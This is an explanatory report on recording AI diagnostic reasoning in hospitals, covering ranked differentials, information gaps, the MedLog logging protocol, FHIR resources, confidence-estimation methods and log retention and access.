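# Logging AI diagnostic reasoning: ranked hypotheses, missing information, and the effect on clinicians

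## What a diagnostic log is and who reads it

A diagnostic log is the structured record that an AI system stores when it helps to diagnose a patient. It holds the system's inputs, its ranked list of diagnoses, the facts that were missing, and the output at each step. Diagnoses are wrong often enough to give people a reason to read these logs. In *Using conversant artificial intelligence to improve diagnostic reasoning*, Scott, Miller and Crock (2024) report that an estimated 10–15% of diagnoses are incorrect and that misdiagnosis seriously harms or kills one in every 200 patients admitted to hospital. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) report in *A global log for medical AI* that by May 2025 at least 377 healthcare systems and providers in the United States had piloted or adopted generative AI, for tasks from decision support to claims processing. They found no broadly adopted standard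 for recording each use.

### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

A clinician uses the patient's complaint and history to form a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Ordering the conditions, usually by probability and sometimes by danger, gives a ranked differential. The clinician then chooses a question, examination or test whose result would distinguish between the conditions, and revises the list when the result arrives. An information gap is an unknown fact that could change the ranking or the next action. The clinician keeps gathering information and revising the list until one condition is likely enough to act on, or until nothing more they could learn would change the treatment.

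A patient in a Boston hospital's records came to an emergency department with pain in the upper right abdomen, shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. The cause was a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, though a complication in the abdomen would be the natural first guess. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the case through Decision2Care, a research system that works up emergency patients, and asked for its differential after every step. From the history alone, the system gave cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, a probability of 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The history named cholecystitis as the reason for the operation. The probability of pulmonary embolism was 0.05 at that point, and it rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest.

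A doctor who stopped at the first plausible explanation would have missed the clot. Settling on a diagnosis before there is enough information is called premature closure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. A clinician who saw "cholecystitis, 0.89" on a screen, knew that the gallbladder was gone, and still called off the chest scan would have made both mistakes. A reviewer can detect premature closure from the tests that nobody ordered. Automation bias is harder to detect afterwards, because the reviewer also has to know what the screen showed and what the clinician believed before looking at it.

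### Four records

An AI-assisted diagnosis can leave four kinds of record, and discussions of "the AI's reasoning" often slide from one to another.

| Record | What it holds | Who or what writes it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The text a language model produces on the way to its answer | The model | Engineers and researchers |
| Diagnostic log | Inputs, ranked differentials, information gaps and outputs, step by step | Software around the model | Review panels, monitoring teams, regulators, courts |
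| Display | The part of the output on the clinician's screen during care | The model, in a layout that the vendor or hospital chose | The treating clinician |
| Chart note | The signed entry in the patient's record | The clinician, sometimes from a machine's draft | Other clinicians, the patient, courts |

These records can differ greatly for the same patient. Decision2Care generates no text, so it leaves no reasoning trace. Its log is still long, because each case involved a mean of 233 small questions and the underlying model produced a probability for each. A display might show only three diagnoses and a suggested scan. The chart note might then read "pulmonary embolism on CT" and not mention the software.

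MedLog, the logging protocol that Noori and colleagues propose, builds part of this separation into its format. One field holds internal artifacts, such as reasoning traces, for researchers and engineers. Another holds what the system shows to patients or clinicians, which may include a rationale distilled from the trace. The first field is optional, so a hospital could follow the protocol without keeping any reasoning traces, and a clinician could read a rationale without seeing the trace it came from.

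The separation also matters for interpreting the evidence. An experiment in which physicians look at a machine's ranked list tests a display. It doesn't test whether a stored log helps a review panel six months later, which far fewer people have studied.

Two older kinds of document are similar to the diagnostic log but cannot replace it. The audit log of an electronic health record timestamps activity in the record system but does not capture the use of AI models. A model card describes a model before deployment (its architecture, test results, intended use and known limitations) but does not record what the model received and returned for a particular patient.

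### The readers and what each needs

The treating clinician has the least time of any reader and will not go through 233 probabilities at the bedside. The clinician needs the display more than the log, to see which diagnoses lead, which findings count against them, and what information is still missing.

Hospitals review missed diagnoses at morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians ask what their colleagues knew at each step and why they did or did not order a test. The reviewers need one patient's case in chronological order, with the information available at each step. In the embolism case, they would want to see that the clot was already on the list at 0.05 before any scan, and which result changed that number. A chart note written after the chest CT is a poor source for this because its author already knows the diagnosis.

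The hospital team that monitors the system has the opposite need, because it looks for patterns across many patients. The best example so far comes from the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, where Noori and colleagues logged BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. In 114 days it generated 223,840 records for 212 patients, more than a thousand each. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms fell in the first hour, at much the same rate in patients who later deteriorated and in those who stayed stable. The team then withheld alerts during that hour. The log also revealed a fault that no one could see at the bedside. As the last laboratory results grew older, from under 2 hours to over 22, the predicted risk fell, even in patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours. BEACON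 predicts deterioration and does not rank diagnoses, so this is evidence for logging medical AI in general, but a diagnostic system could have the same kind of unrecorded information gap.

A regulator cares mainly about whether a product performs in use as it did in testing, for which populations, and in which version, and less about any one patient. Noori and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has stressed that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of a generative system, and they infer that systematic monitoring is required. Scott and colleagues note that Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, wants developers to show that the text they used to train and test a model suits Australian patients. That information describes the model before release, and a log can add evidence of how it performs afterwards.

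Courts ask who knew what and when, so the log has to record what appeared on the clinician's screen as well as what the model computed. A doctor can hardly be held responsible for a probability that the software never displayed. Bao and colleagues cite the view that accountability depends on what each party can know and control, and the American Medical Association's proposal that developers, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility. The law on keeping and disclosing logs is a separate subject.

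Patients mostly read the chart note. Since April 2021, US federal law has given them fast access to all parts of their medical record. Wise (2024), in *For Whom the Note Scrolls*, reports a large survey in which 21% of specialists and 26% of primary care providers said they had changed how they document differentials, and 22% of the physicians thought that sharing had made their notes less valuable to other clinicians. These are self-reports, and the survey did not compare the notes themselves. If the answers are accurate, the chart note is becoming a less reliable record of which diagnoses the doctor considered. A separate log could preserve the AI's full differential, including diagnoses that might frighten the patient, but it would not preserve the doctor's. It would also raise the question of whether patients may read the log.

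### Auditability, explainability and accuracy

A diagnosis is auditable if someone who was not present can reconstruct how the system reached it and test that reconstruction. Explainability is looser and requires only that the system can give a person an understandable account of its output. A diagnosis is accurate if it is right. A system can have any of these properties without the others.

Bao and colleagues compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, an agent built on a language model that requests examinations and tests and explains its decisions in prose. On 546 emergency admissions, MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 was right 91.7% of the time, against 86.5% for Decision2Care, and in appendicitis it was right in 99.2% of runs. Even a correct, well-explained diagnosis from MIRA-v2 is hard to audit, however. The transcript of a correct appendicitis diagnosis lists every test the agent requested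 and gives sensible reasons, but a model's explanation may omit the findings that led to its decision, and MIRA-v2 does not store the options it weighed at each step or the weight of each. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the transcript whether the diagnosis rested on the CT report or on a phrase in the history. The reviewer can repeat the work-up without the CT report in around 100 seconds, but this produces a new answer and a new explanation, with no stored probabilities to compare between the two runs.

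One patient's recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but Decision2Care wrongly diagnosed acute cholecystitis with high confidence. The log shows that its confidence jumped at an ultrasound report describing the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and that it never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests, which can indicate pancreatitis. When the investigators added the patient's result for one of these enzymes, lipase, and repeated the diagnosis, the answer did not change but the confidence fell to 0.62. That was low enough for the system to pass the case to a clinician, which it does below 0.70. A review panel would have two things to fix, the weight given to the radiologist's wording and the missing blood test.

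This example calls for caution because the system's own developers did the auditing, on old records, and no clinician used the log to care for anyone. The investigators also queried the stepwise differential separately, and it did not affect the choice of tests. A jump in probability after an ultrasound report strongly suggests that the report drove the diagnosis, but repeating the diagnosis with altered evidence tests this directly.

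### From Weed's chart to language models

People wanted medical records to show clinical reasoning before hospitals used AI. In the 1950s Lawrence Weed, then at Yale, objected to his residents' haphazard notes, and in *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* Weed (1968) called for a more organized record and a more positive attitude to the computer. His problem-oriented record gave each of the patient's problems its own entry, with the patient's account, the objective findings, an assessment and a plan. Takeda, in *What has Changed after Dr. Lawrence Weed's paper in 1968?*, describes the care behind it as a cycle of hypothesis, test and revision, and says all of this belongs in the record. By 1973, according to *Problem-oriented documentation*, 73% of US medical schools taught some form of the problem-oriented record. But Froom (1974), in *The Problem Oriented Medical Record*, observed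 that nobody had yet proved that it benefited patients or assessed how much of physicians' time it took. Weed's computer version, PROMIS, did not last. Some clinicians found it too authoritarian, and many saw structured data entry as a waste of time.

Programs that made their own diagnoses appeared in the 1970s. MYCIN advised on infections by chaining if-then rules, and *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a user could question it. If the user typed WHY when the program requested a fact, it showed the rule that needed the fact and the goal that the rule served. HOW showed the rules, or the user's own earlier answers, behind a conclusion. The replies came from a "history tree", a record of every goal, every rule the program tried, and why a rule failed, so a doctor could also ask why it had ruled out streptococcus. This record is the closest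 early equivalent of today's diagnostic log. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered over 500 diseases and ranked them by score. For each candidate it kept four lists: findings the disease explained, expected findings that were absent, findings it left unexplained, and findings not yet known to be present or absent. The program used the last list to choose its next questions. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982), Miller, Pople and Myers judged it too unreliable for clinical use and still in need of a way to explain its "thinking". DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital began in the mid-1980s, and its commercial rivals gave doctors a ranked list of diagnoses. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) reports how four such programs did on 105 difficult cases set by ten experts.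 The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. Each program missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts thought reasonable, but added about two per case that the experts had overlooked and found relevant.

Language models removed the need to enter findings in each developer's own vocabulary, as users of those four programs had to. A language model can read the notes as clinicians wrote them, propose a differential with reasons, and re-order it when a new result arrives. Software can also write the log without anyone typing, which was never true of Weed's record. But an automatic log takes away some of the work of thinking a case through. Weed wanted the student to go "through the labor of organizing his thoughts", and Wise suggests keeping AI out of the assessment and plan for much the same reason.

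The larger loss is the link between an explanation and what caused the conclusion. When a user asked HOW, MYCIN listed the rules that had produced its conclusion. A language model explains its conclusion by generating more text, which can leave out the finding that mattered. Decision2Care restores part of the link by having its model assign probabilities to a fixed set of options, then applying simple rules to those probabilities. This means the model can't score any option outside that set.

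## What to record at each step

A reviewer can test a diagnosis only against what the software stored at the time. Noori and colleagues' MedLog specifies what to store. They modelled it on syslog, the protocol that networked computers use to send event messages to a central server. Each time software sends data to an AI model for an answer, MedLog creates one record with nine fields.

### The nine fields

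Four of the MedLog fields identify the event. The header records an event identifier, the MedLog version, and the times when the software fetched the inputs and called the model. The model field records the model's name and exact version, because a vendor can update a model between two patients. The user field identifies the program that called the model and, where possible, the person behind the request. Identifying that person is harder on a ward where a team shares the care than in a clinic where one doctor sees the patient. The target field identifies the patient.

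The inputs field holds what the model received, including the instructions and prompt for a language model. For a large input such as a CT scan, the record can hold an identifier instead, if it still leads to the same scan years later. Without this field, no one can do a re-run test, which means removing or changing one input, repeating the diagnosis, and seeing whether the output changes.

Besides a reasoning trace, the optional field for internal artifacts can hold documents the software looked up, confidence scores, messages between agents and, for a model with a memory, a snapshot of that memory. The outputs field holds the predictions, text and recommendations intended for a clinician or patient, but it does not prove that anyone read them. The audit log of the electronic health record can help, because it shows what clinicians opened and did after the output appeared.

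The last two fields are feedback, which is any rating or comment from the user, and outcomes, which are the actions the clinician took and what happened to the patient. Outcomes are the hardest field to fill because the result may come months later, in another hospital's records. Even when it comes quickly, it can be unclear whether the recommendation led to the clinician's action, since a doctor may do what was recommended for their own reasons. Noori and colleagues therefore suggest storing the strength of each link, so that a clinician's own statement that two events are connected counts for more than the events happening close together.

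### How several messages make one record

The software sends each record in pieces because the fields fill up at different times. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* defines five kinds of message for this: start, artifact, output, outcome and feedback. The start message carries the header, model, user, target and inputs. The software sends it before the model answers, so a record of the attempt survives even if the model fails. The other messages follow as their contents become available, and an outcome may arrive weeks later. The specification makes every message write-once, so a correction has to be a new message and reviewers can still see the original.

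A diagnostic system often calls a model several times for one patient. It might read the triage note, search a set of guidelines, and then use a second model to criticise its draft list of diagnoses. Each call has its own record. Every message has an event ID, a run ID shared by all messages in the same run, and a parent event ID that points to the earlier event it expands on. Together, these IDs let a reviewer put the steps back in order and see which one led to which.

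In version 0.0.1 of the specification, however, only the event ID is compulsory. A hospital could follow the specification and still store an outcome with no run ID or parent event ID to connect it to a prediction. Reviews of a diagnosis often examine the order of the steps, so the hospital should make both IDs compulsory. It should also send the messages in the background so that a slow logging server never delays an alert or a recommendation.

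### Four pilots without a differential

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog on four systems that hospitals were already running or testing.

| Site | What the AI did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
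| San Diego | Answered questions for a quality report on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted which patients would miss appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

None of the four pilots produced a differential diagnosis. Only the San Diego system used a language model to read clinical notes, and it filled in a report afterward rather than advising on care. Noori and colleagues say that future work should demonstrate MedLog on generative and agentic systems. The pilots therefore do not show whether the format works for diagnostic reasoning.

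In the Bern log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, which confirmed the clinicians' complaint about alarms at admission. The more worrying problem was how the model handled old laboratory results. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last measurement grew from under 2 hours to over 22. Doctors order tests when they are worried, and the model had partly come to treat a recent test as a sign of that worry. Its developers had anticipated the problem, but an earlier study on stored data had found only a minor effect. That study left out the times when a key blood test or blood pressure value was missing, which is when the problem does the most harm. The pilot team found it because they could work out how old each result was at every prediction. A diagnostic log should store the time of each input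 as well as its value, because a day-old result can look current when up-to-date information is actually missing.

In the same log, clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of a circulatory alarm 74% of the time, against 60% in comparison periods for the same patients. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctors may have noticed the patient getting worse at the same time as the software detected it. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from their records.

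If a hospital stores only the final answer, it can't tell how much the language model's answers varied. In San Diego, the software put each question to the model seven times and took the majority answer, and MedLog kept all seven. On average, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time. Agreement was almost perfect when the model only had to find a documented fact, such as whether the patient had refused treatment, but it fell to 86.4% when the model had to identify an infection from the notes. For 36.6% of patients, the answers conflicted at least once on whether a note meant that the patient had already left the hospital. A language model's ranked differential may well vary as much, so the log should record how many times the software asked and keep every ranking.

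In Ho Chi Minh City, the system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. This kept the log small enough for a clinician to annotate 1,105 of the records. But the log has no entry for a patient who deteriorated without an alert, so it cannot be used on its own to count the conditions the model missed, which are the main reason to keep a log for a diagnostic tool.

### Where the ranked list and the missing facts go

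MedLog has no specific field for a ranked differential or for information gaps, but both fit into existing fields. The full ranking, with its probabilities, belongs in the internal artifacts, and the shorter list the clinician saw belongs in the outputs. Information gaps can be recorded the same way, with the full list in the artifacts and the displayed version in the outputs. Recording them is better than leaving reviewers to work them out from the inputs, because a missing blood pressure reading, for example, could mean that nobody took it, that the result never reached the software, or that the software did not request it.

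MedLog's artifacts field is optional, so a hospital could comply with MedLog without keeping the complete ranking of hypotheses. Any hospital that logs a diagnostic system should require that field to include the ranking and the list of missing information, even if it leaves out the reasoning trace.

Some systems already generate most of this material. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes liteOdyssey, in which a language model follows a written diagnostic procedure in eight phases. The system returns a ranked differential, with the supporting evidence and a confidence class for each candidate. It also returns a trace of the tools it used, the intermediate rankings, and its final comparison of the leading candidate with rarer ones. The ranked list would fit the outputs field and the trace would fit the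 artifacts. The developers would have to add a list of missing information.

The table below shows a complete record for one step, after the first blood test and electrocardiogram (ECG) of a man with chest pain. The patient, system and figures are invented.

| Field | Content | Message and time |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event E3; run R1; parent event E2 (the ranking before the ECG); inputs fetched 10:14:05; model called 10:14:07; MedLog 0.0.1 | Start, 10:14 |
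| Model | ExampleDx, version 2.3; model card MC-23 | Start, 10:14 |
| User | Emergency department software, for Dr A (staff ID 5521) | Start, 10:14 |
| Target | Patient 80417 (pseudonym) | Start, 10:14 |
| Inputs | Prompt template 7. Man, 58, sudden severe chest pain for two hours, history of high blood pressure. Blood pressure 164/92, right arm, 09:41. Troponin normal, sample taken 09:50. ECG at 09:58, no sign of a blocked coronary artery | Start, 10:14 |
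| Internal artifacts | Ranking by probability: acute coronary syndrome 0.47; aortic dissection 0.19; pulmonary embolism 0.16; pericarditis 0.06; all others 0.12. Gaps: blood pressure in left arm (not measured; could raise dissection); second troponin (due 12:50; could raise or lower coronary syndrome); recent surgery or long journey (not asked; could raise embolism). Reasoning trace: stored separately as T-88 | Artifact, 10:14 |
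| Outputs | On screen: 1. acute coronary syndrome, 2. aortic dissection, 3. pulmonary embolism, without probabilities. Advice: "Measure blood pressure in both arms" | Output, 10:14 |
| Outcomes | Left arm 126/78 at 10:31. CT scan at 11:20 found aortic dissection. Link to the advice: closeness in time only | Outcome, 10:31 and 11:24 |
| Feedback | Dr A: "Useful list, but I was going to check this anyway" | Feedback, 12:05 |

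Aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and one sign of it is a large difference in blood pressure between the arms. A review panel could learn from this record that the system ranked the tear second and identified the measurement that would raise it, and that Dr A saw both. The panel could also see that the screen omitted the probabilities, so Dr A could not know that the system had rated the first diagnosis more than twice as likely as the second. Dr A's comment gives the panel a reason not to credit the software with the discovery. How the system should calculate the 0.47 and how it should choose and describe the gaps are separate problems.

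### Storing the same step in FHIR

Many hospitals exchange patient data in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation HL7. It divides data into units called resources, each holding one kind of information, such as a test result or a diagnosis. Noori and colleagues suggest linking MedLog records to these resources, so that a log entry refers to the same patient, clinician and test result as the health record.

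FHIR has no resource designed for an AI system's ranked differential, though two come close. The Condition resource, which normally holds a diagnosis, has a status called "differential" for a candidate still under consideration. But Condition has no probability field, and storing every candidate this way could fill a patient's record with diseases the patient never had. RiskAssessment suits a ranked list better because it holds several possible outcomes, each with a probability and a rationale, although it describes what may happen to a patient more naturally than what the patient already has.

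For missing data, the best match is GuidanceResponse, which holds a decision-support system's reply. It can list further data that the system needs or that would make its answer more accurate, but it has no dedicated field for how the missing fact would change the ranking. If the clinician orders a test to get the missing data, the order is recorded as a ServiceRequest. Provenance records where a piece of data came from and who or what produced it, and AuditEvent records who opened or changed it and when.

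HL7 is also writing a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, for marking data that AI has produced or altered. It requires every such resource to carry the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The code doesn't show which AI was involved or how much it contributed. An optional Provenance entry can add the model and its version, the model card, the prompt, the patient data the model received, and any person who reviewed the output. Because this entry is optional, its absence doesn't mean that no AI was involved. The guide also relies on honest labelling, since it offers no method for detecting undeclared AI use.

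The guide is not yet an official standard. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a December post, announced that HL7 members would soon vote on it and that developers would test it in January. As of August 2026, the group was still working through the comments from that vote and aiming for a first release for trial use, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a report of a developers' meeting. The biggest open question was whether to make the label mandatory. The working version HL7 has since put online makes it mandatory and adds a way to record how certain an AI inference is, which might be used to record a diagnosis's probability. That version is still marked "not an authorized publication".

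Malte Sussdorff, a developer, told the meeting that his product follows the guide in two German practices with about ten doctors. The software turns speech into text, hides the patient's identity, and has a language model suggest FHIR entries for the doctor to approve. The guide has no instructions for such chains of models, so his team stores the transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance. Diagnostic systems need to do the same so that, if speech recognition drops the word "no" from "no chest pain", a reviewer can tell that the error came before the diagnosis.

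A more basic limit is that the guide covers only data in FHIR form, and a diagnosis that the software listed but the doctor dismissed may never become a FHIR resource that can be labeled. FHIR is therefore better suited to showing how AI contributed to the chart note, while a MedLog record is better suited to preserving the rejected diagnoses. A hospital could connect the two by putting the MedLog event ID in the Provenance entry.

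### How much to keep, how long, and for whom

The first decision is whether to log every step or only the last. Logging only the last step is easier, and it is enough to measure how often the system was right. But it would omit the most useful part of the embolism case, the rise in the clot's probability with each scan. The argument for logging every step is stronger for agentic systems. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as systems in which an intermediate finding can change what the system does next, so the system may reach the same final answer for two patients by different routes. The paper adds that visible steps do not guarantee a faithful account of the computation behind them, so logging every step makes testing possible but does not replace it.

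Detailed logging produces many records. The San Diego system created a median of 63 per patient to complete a single form. For diagnosis, a sensible compromise is to keep a permanent entry whenever new information arrives or the display changes, and to keep records of the smaller calls in between for a shorter time.

For each candidate diagnosis, the log should hold both a code and the model's original words. A monitoring team can count coded diagnoses and probabilities across thousands of patients, which it cannot easily do with paragraphs. But codes lose detail, and a candidate such as "reaction to the new tablet, probably" may not fit any of them. The log should also hold the full text of the prompt. The exact wording is essential because a small change can alter a language model's answer.

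Full text contains more private information, and storing pointers to the patient's data instead of copies can limit the exposure. The Bern team did this, filling each record with references to cells in the research database. Pointers also save space, but they are fragile. If a laboratory corrects a result, the pointer may lead to a value that the model never received. When Bern's hospital moved to a new data system in 2024, the BEACON team had to map its data again. Each pointer should therefore identify a fixed version of the data, and the hospital has to keep that version for as long as it keeps the log.

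Storage is the main argument for sampling. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would generate gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day. They suggest full tracing during pilots and after major updates, then tracing either a random sample or cases that show a sign of risk. Random samples represent common events well but can miss small groups. In the New York pilot, 58.5% of patients missed their evening appointments, while the model had predicted 31.7%. Those appointments made up only 2,122 of 2.9 million records, so a random 1% sample would have kept about 21 of them. Triggered traces are biased toward cases that already looked unusual. They would miss a patient whom the system wrongly judged to be at low risk, the kind of patient a morbidity and mortality conference is most likely to discuss.

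For a diagnostic system, this suggests keeping a short record for every patient of the inputs, the ranked hypotheses, the missing information and what was displayed, and sampling only bulky items such as reasoning traces. The people whose performance the log measures should not set the sampling rules alone. Noori and colleagues warn that developers could reduce the number of recorded adverse events by narrowing what they log. These rules don't cover doctors who consult public chatbots on their personal phones, so even a complete log underestimates how much AI a hospital uses.

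Long retention helps because errors and drift can take years to show. Clalit Health Services in Israel ran a model that predicted hospital admissions, and in March 2023 its laboratories switched to a new test kit for one of the model's inputs. The values drifted over the next 18 months. Monitoring software caught the change in mid-2023 by comparing new results with those from the training period, which began in 2018. The effect on predictions was small, but detecting the change required the old data. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Audit and Disclosure Logs* (2018) calls for keeping health systems' ordinary audit records as long as the medical record, and generally for at least ten years. That standard predates today's diagnostic AI, which produces much larger traces. Long retention also increases storage costs and the amount of sensitive data that a breach could expose. Noori and colleagues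 suggest keeping summaries for a long time and detailed artifacts for a shorter one. If the hospital wants to repeat old diagnoses, it also has to keep access to the old version of the model, which it may not be able to do when a vendor hosts it.

Deciding who can access the log is the most delicate choice, because it contains information about clinicians as well as patients, such as whether a doctor dismissed a correct suggestion or took forty minutes to open it. Wide access would help colleagues learn from errors, but doctors who expect managers to search the log for mistakes may avoid the system or leave no feedback. Noori and colleagues recommend role-based access and a governing body with strong clinician representation. A review panel could then open one patient's full record, while the monitoring team worked mostly with pseudonymized records and totals.

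Vendors should also have limited access to the records, as should anyone outside the hospital who asks for them in bulk, because an attacker with enough inputs, outputs and reasoning traces could imitate a company's model or work out whose data had trained it. Patients have perhaps the best claim to see their own entries, and Noori and colleagues propose including AI interactions in the health data that patients can download. The hospital should also log who opens each record, and FHIR's AuditEvent resource already provides a format for this.

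## Recording ranked hypotheses

In the example record for the man with chest pain, acute coronary syndrome had a probability of 0.47. Developers can get such a number from a language model in several ways, which may give different numbers for the same patient. The log therefore has to include the method as well as the ranking.

### Five ways to rank

The simplest ranking is the order in which the model lists its diagnoses. This works with any model and requires nothing extra, but it doesn't show how much more likely one diagnosis is than the next. The top two could have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, or 0.31 and 0.30. Unless the prompt asks for a particular order, a reader also can't know whether the first diagnosis is the most likely or the most dangerous.

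Verbal confidence is a word such as "high" or "low" attached to each diagnosis. It is quick to read, but models can differ in how they use the words. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared two models on the same cases of blistering disease in the mouth. The prompt tied each word to a range of confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 88 of its 200 answers high and 18 low, while Gemini Pro 3 rated 128 high and none low.

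To get a stated probability, the prompt asks the model to write a number beside each diagnosis. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which lists diseases and asks for every one with a probability above 1%, with the probabilities adding up to about 1. This adds a few words to the output and works with any model. However, the model generates the number as it generates any other text, so the number may carry no information about whether the diagnosis is right. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a test on X-rays of children's wrists, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 out of 100 for 99.4% of the images, whether its answer was right or wrong. Newer models can do much better.

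Software can read a hypothesis's probability directly from the language model instead of asking the model to state a number. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. In Decision2Care, Bao and colleagues gave each option a letter code and read the probability of each code. This takes only one call to the model, but it works only where the vendor makes the probabilities available. They also turned the model's "thinking" off for these readings and did not calibrate the results, so a 0.89 from their system does not mean that 89% of such diagnoses are correct.

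The last method is to repeat the question and count the answers, as the San Diego software did. It works with any model, but 15 runs cost about 15 times as much as one. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent, and a model can make the same mistake every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to measure confidence and found that even the best models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident.

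*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) applies three of these methods to one complaint of stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model answered "appendicitis" and, when prompted for its confidence, gave 60%. Ten of 15 repeated runs (67%) gave the same diagnosis. The token method gave 76%, which is the average probability of the word's three tokens, "append" (0.32), "icit" (0.97) and "is" (0.9999). Averaging is an odd choice because once the model has written "append", the rest of the word is nearly automatic and adds almost no information about the patient. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 31%, the probability that the model writes this word. Lettered options avoid the problem because the model doesn't have to spell out the disease.

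The result of counting runs depends on which names are treated as the same disease. The other five runs gave acute gastroenteritis three times and viral gastroenteritis twice. Software records 20% and 13% if it treats these as two diseases, or 33% if it merges them, which is another reason to store a code beside the model's own words. Whole lists are harder still to count. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) ran each case 20 times and calculated the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis. This share is a good measure of how reliably a disease appears, but not of its probability, because a disease ranked fifth on every list would score 100%.

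Researchers disagree about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, another in which token probability did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement did better than stated confidence. It adds that the best method can change with the way researchers measure it, even when the answers stay the same. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found token probability better for every model on 2,487 American medical exam questions, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o, one of the best calibrated models.

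The token method suits exam questions, which have a few fixed options, better than open-ended diagnoses. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues had a small model process each case and then score how predictable each proposed diagnosis was as text. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis scored better than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two times in three. The scores did not reliably put the correct diagnosis ahead of the strongest incorrect one, so they are a poor basis for ordering a list.

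For most hospitals, a stated probability is the sensible default because it works with any vendor's model and they can later check it against outcomes. They could also run the model several times for a sample of patients to see how stable the list is. The log should record the prompt, the number of runs, and any formula the software applied.

### What belongs in each entry

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has had a sharp pain in one side of her chest for two days. All the figures in this example are invented, and the harm weights are explained below.

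| Diagnosis | Probability | Reason for | Reason against | Harm of missing it | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 0.60 | Moved furniture at the weekend | Heart rate 108 at rest | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pneumonia | 0.25 | Cough, temperature 37.9°C | Lungs sound clear | 10 | 2.5 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.10 | Long flight last week, heart rate 108 | No swelling in the legs, normal oxygen level | 100 | 10 |
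| Other | 0.05 | | | Unknown | Unknown |

The "other" entry holds the probability that the right diagnosis is missing from the list. Without it, the probabilities of the three named diseases would have to add up to 1, and muscle strain would rise from 0.60 to 0.63 without any new evidence. A model also needs an explicit way to reject every option. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct choice from 500 medical exam questions and gave the questions to five leading models. The models still chose one of the wrong answers 55–81% of the time, depending on the model. A model may not use an "other" entry well, but a monitoring team can check whether it does. If 20% of patients have an unlisted disease and "other" averages 0.05, the system's lists are too narrow.

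An entry is easier to challenge if it gives a reason for and a reason against each diagnosis. In this case, the fast heart rate counts against muscle strain, the leading diagnosis, and in favour of the clot. A list of only the reasons supporting muscle strain would leave it out. A reviewer can also use the recorded reasons to choose which inputs to vary in a re-run test.

### Probability or danger

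Ranked by probability, the hypotheses are muscle strain, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. A missed embolism can kill, whereas a missed strain heals by itself, so embolism has 100 times the harm weight of strain, and pneumonia has ten times the weight of strain. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.6 for strain, 2.5 for pneumonia and 10 for embolism, which reverses the order. A doctor would consider strain the most likely explanation but still want to rule out embolism first.

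The reversed order depends on the weights, which involve a value judgment. The embolism leads as long as its weight is above 25. At 20, its score would be 2.0 and pneumonia would move ahead. "Other" can't have a fixed place because it might contain a bruised rib or a tear in the aorta. The weights also leave out the harm of looking for a disease. If the probability of 0.10 is right, nine in ten patients like this one would be scanned for a clot they don't have.

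*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) describes Pathfinder, an expert system for pathologists that included a model of how bad each combination of true disease and diagnosis would be for a typical patient. Changing the values in this model had little effect on which evidence Pathfinder recommended gathering next, but some effect on the diagnosis. Since patients' preferences vary, the developer let Pathfinder use the values to suggest tests, but not to choose a diagnosis when more than one disease remained possible.

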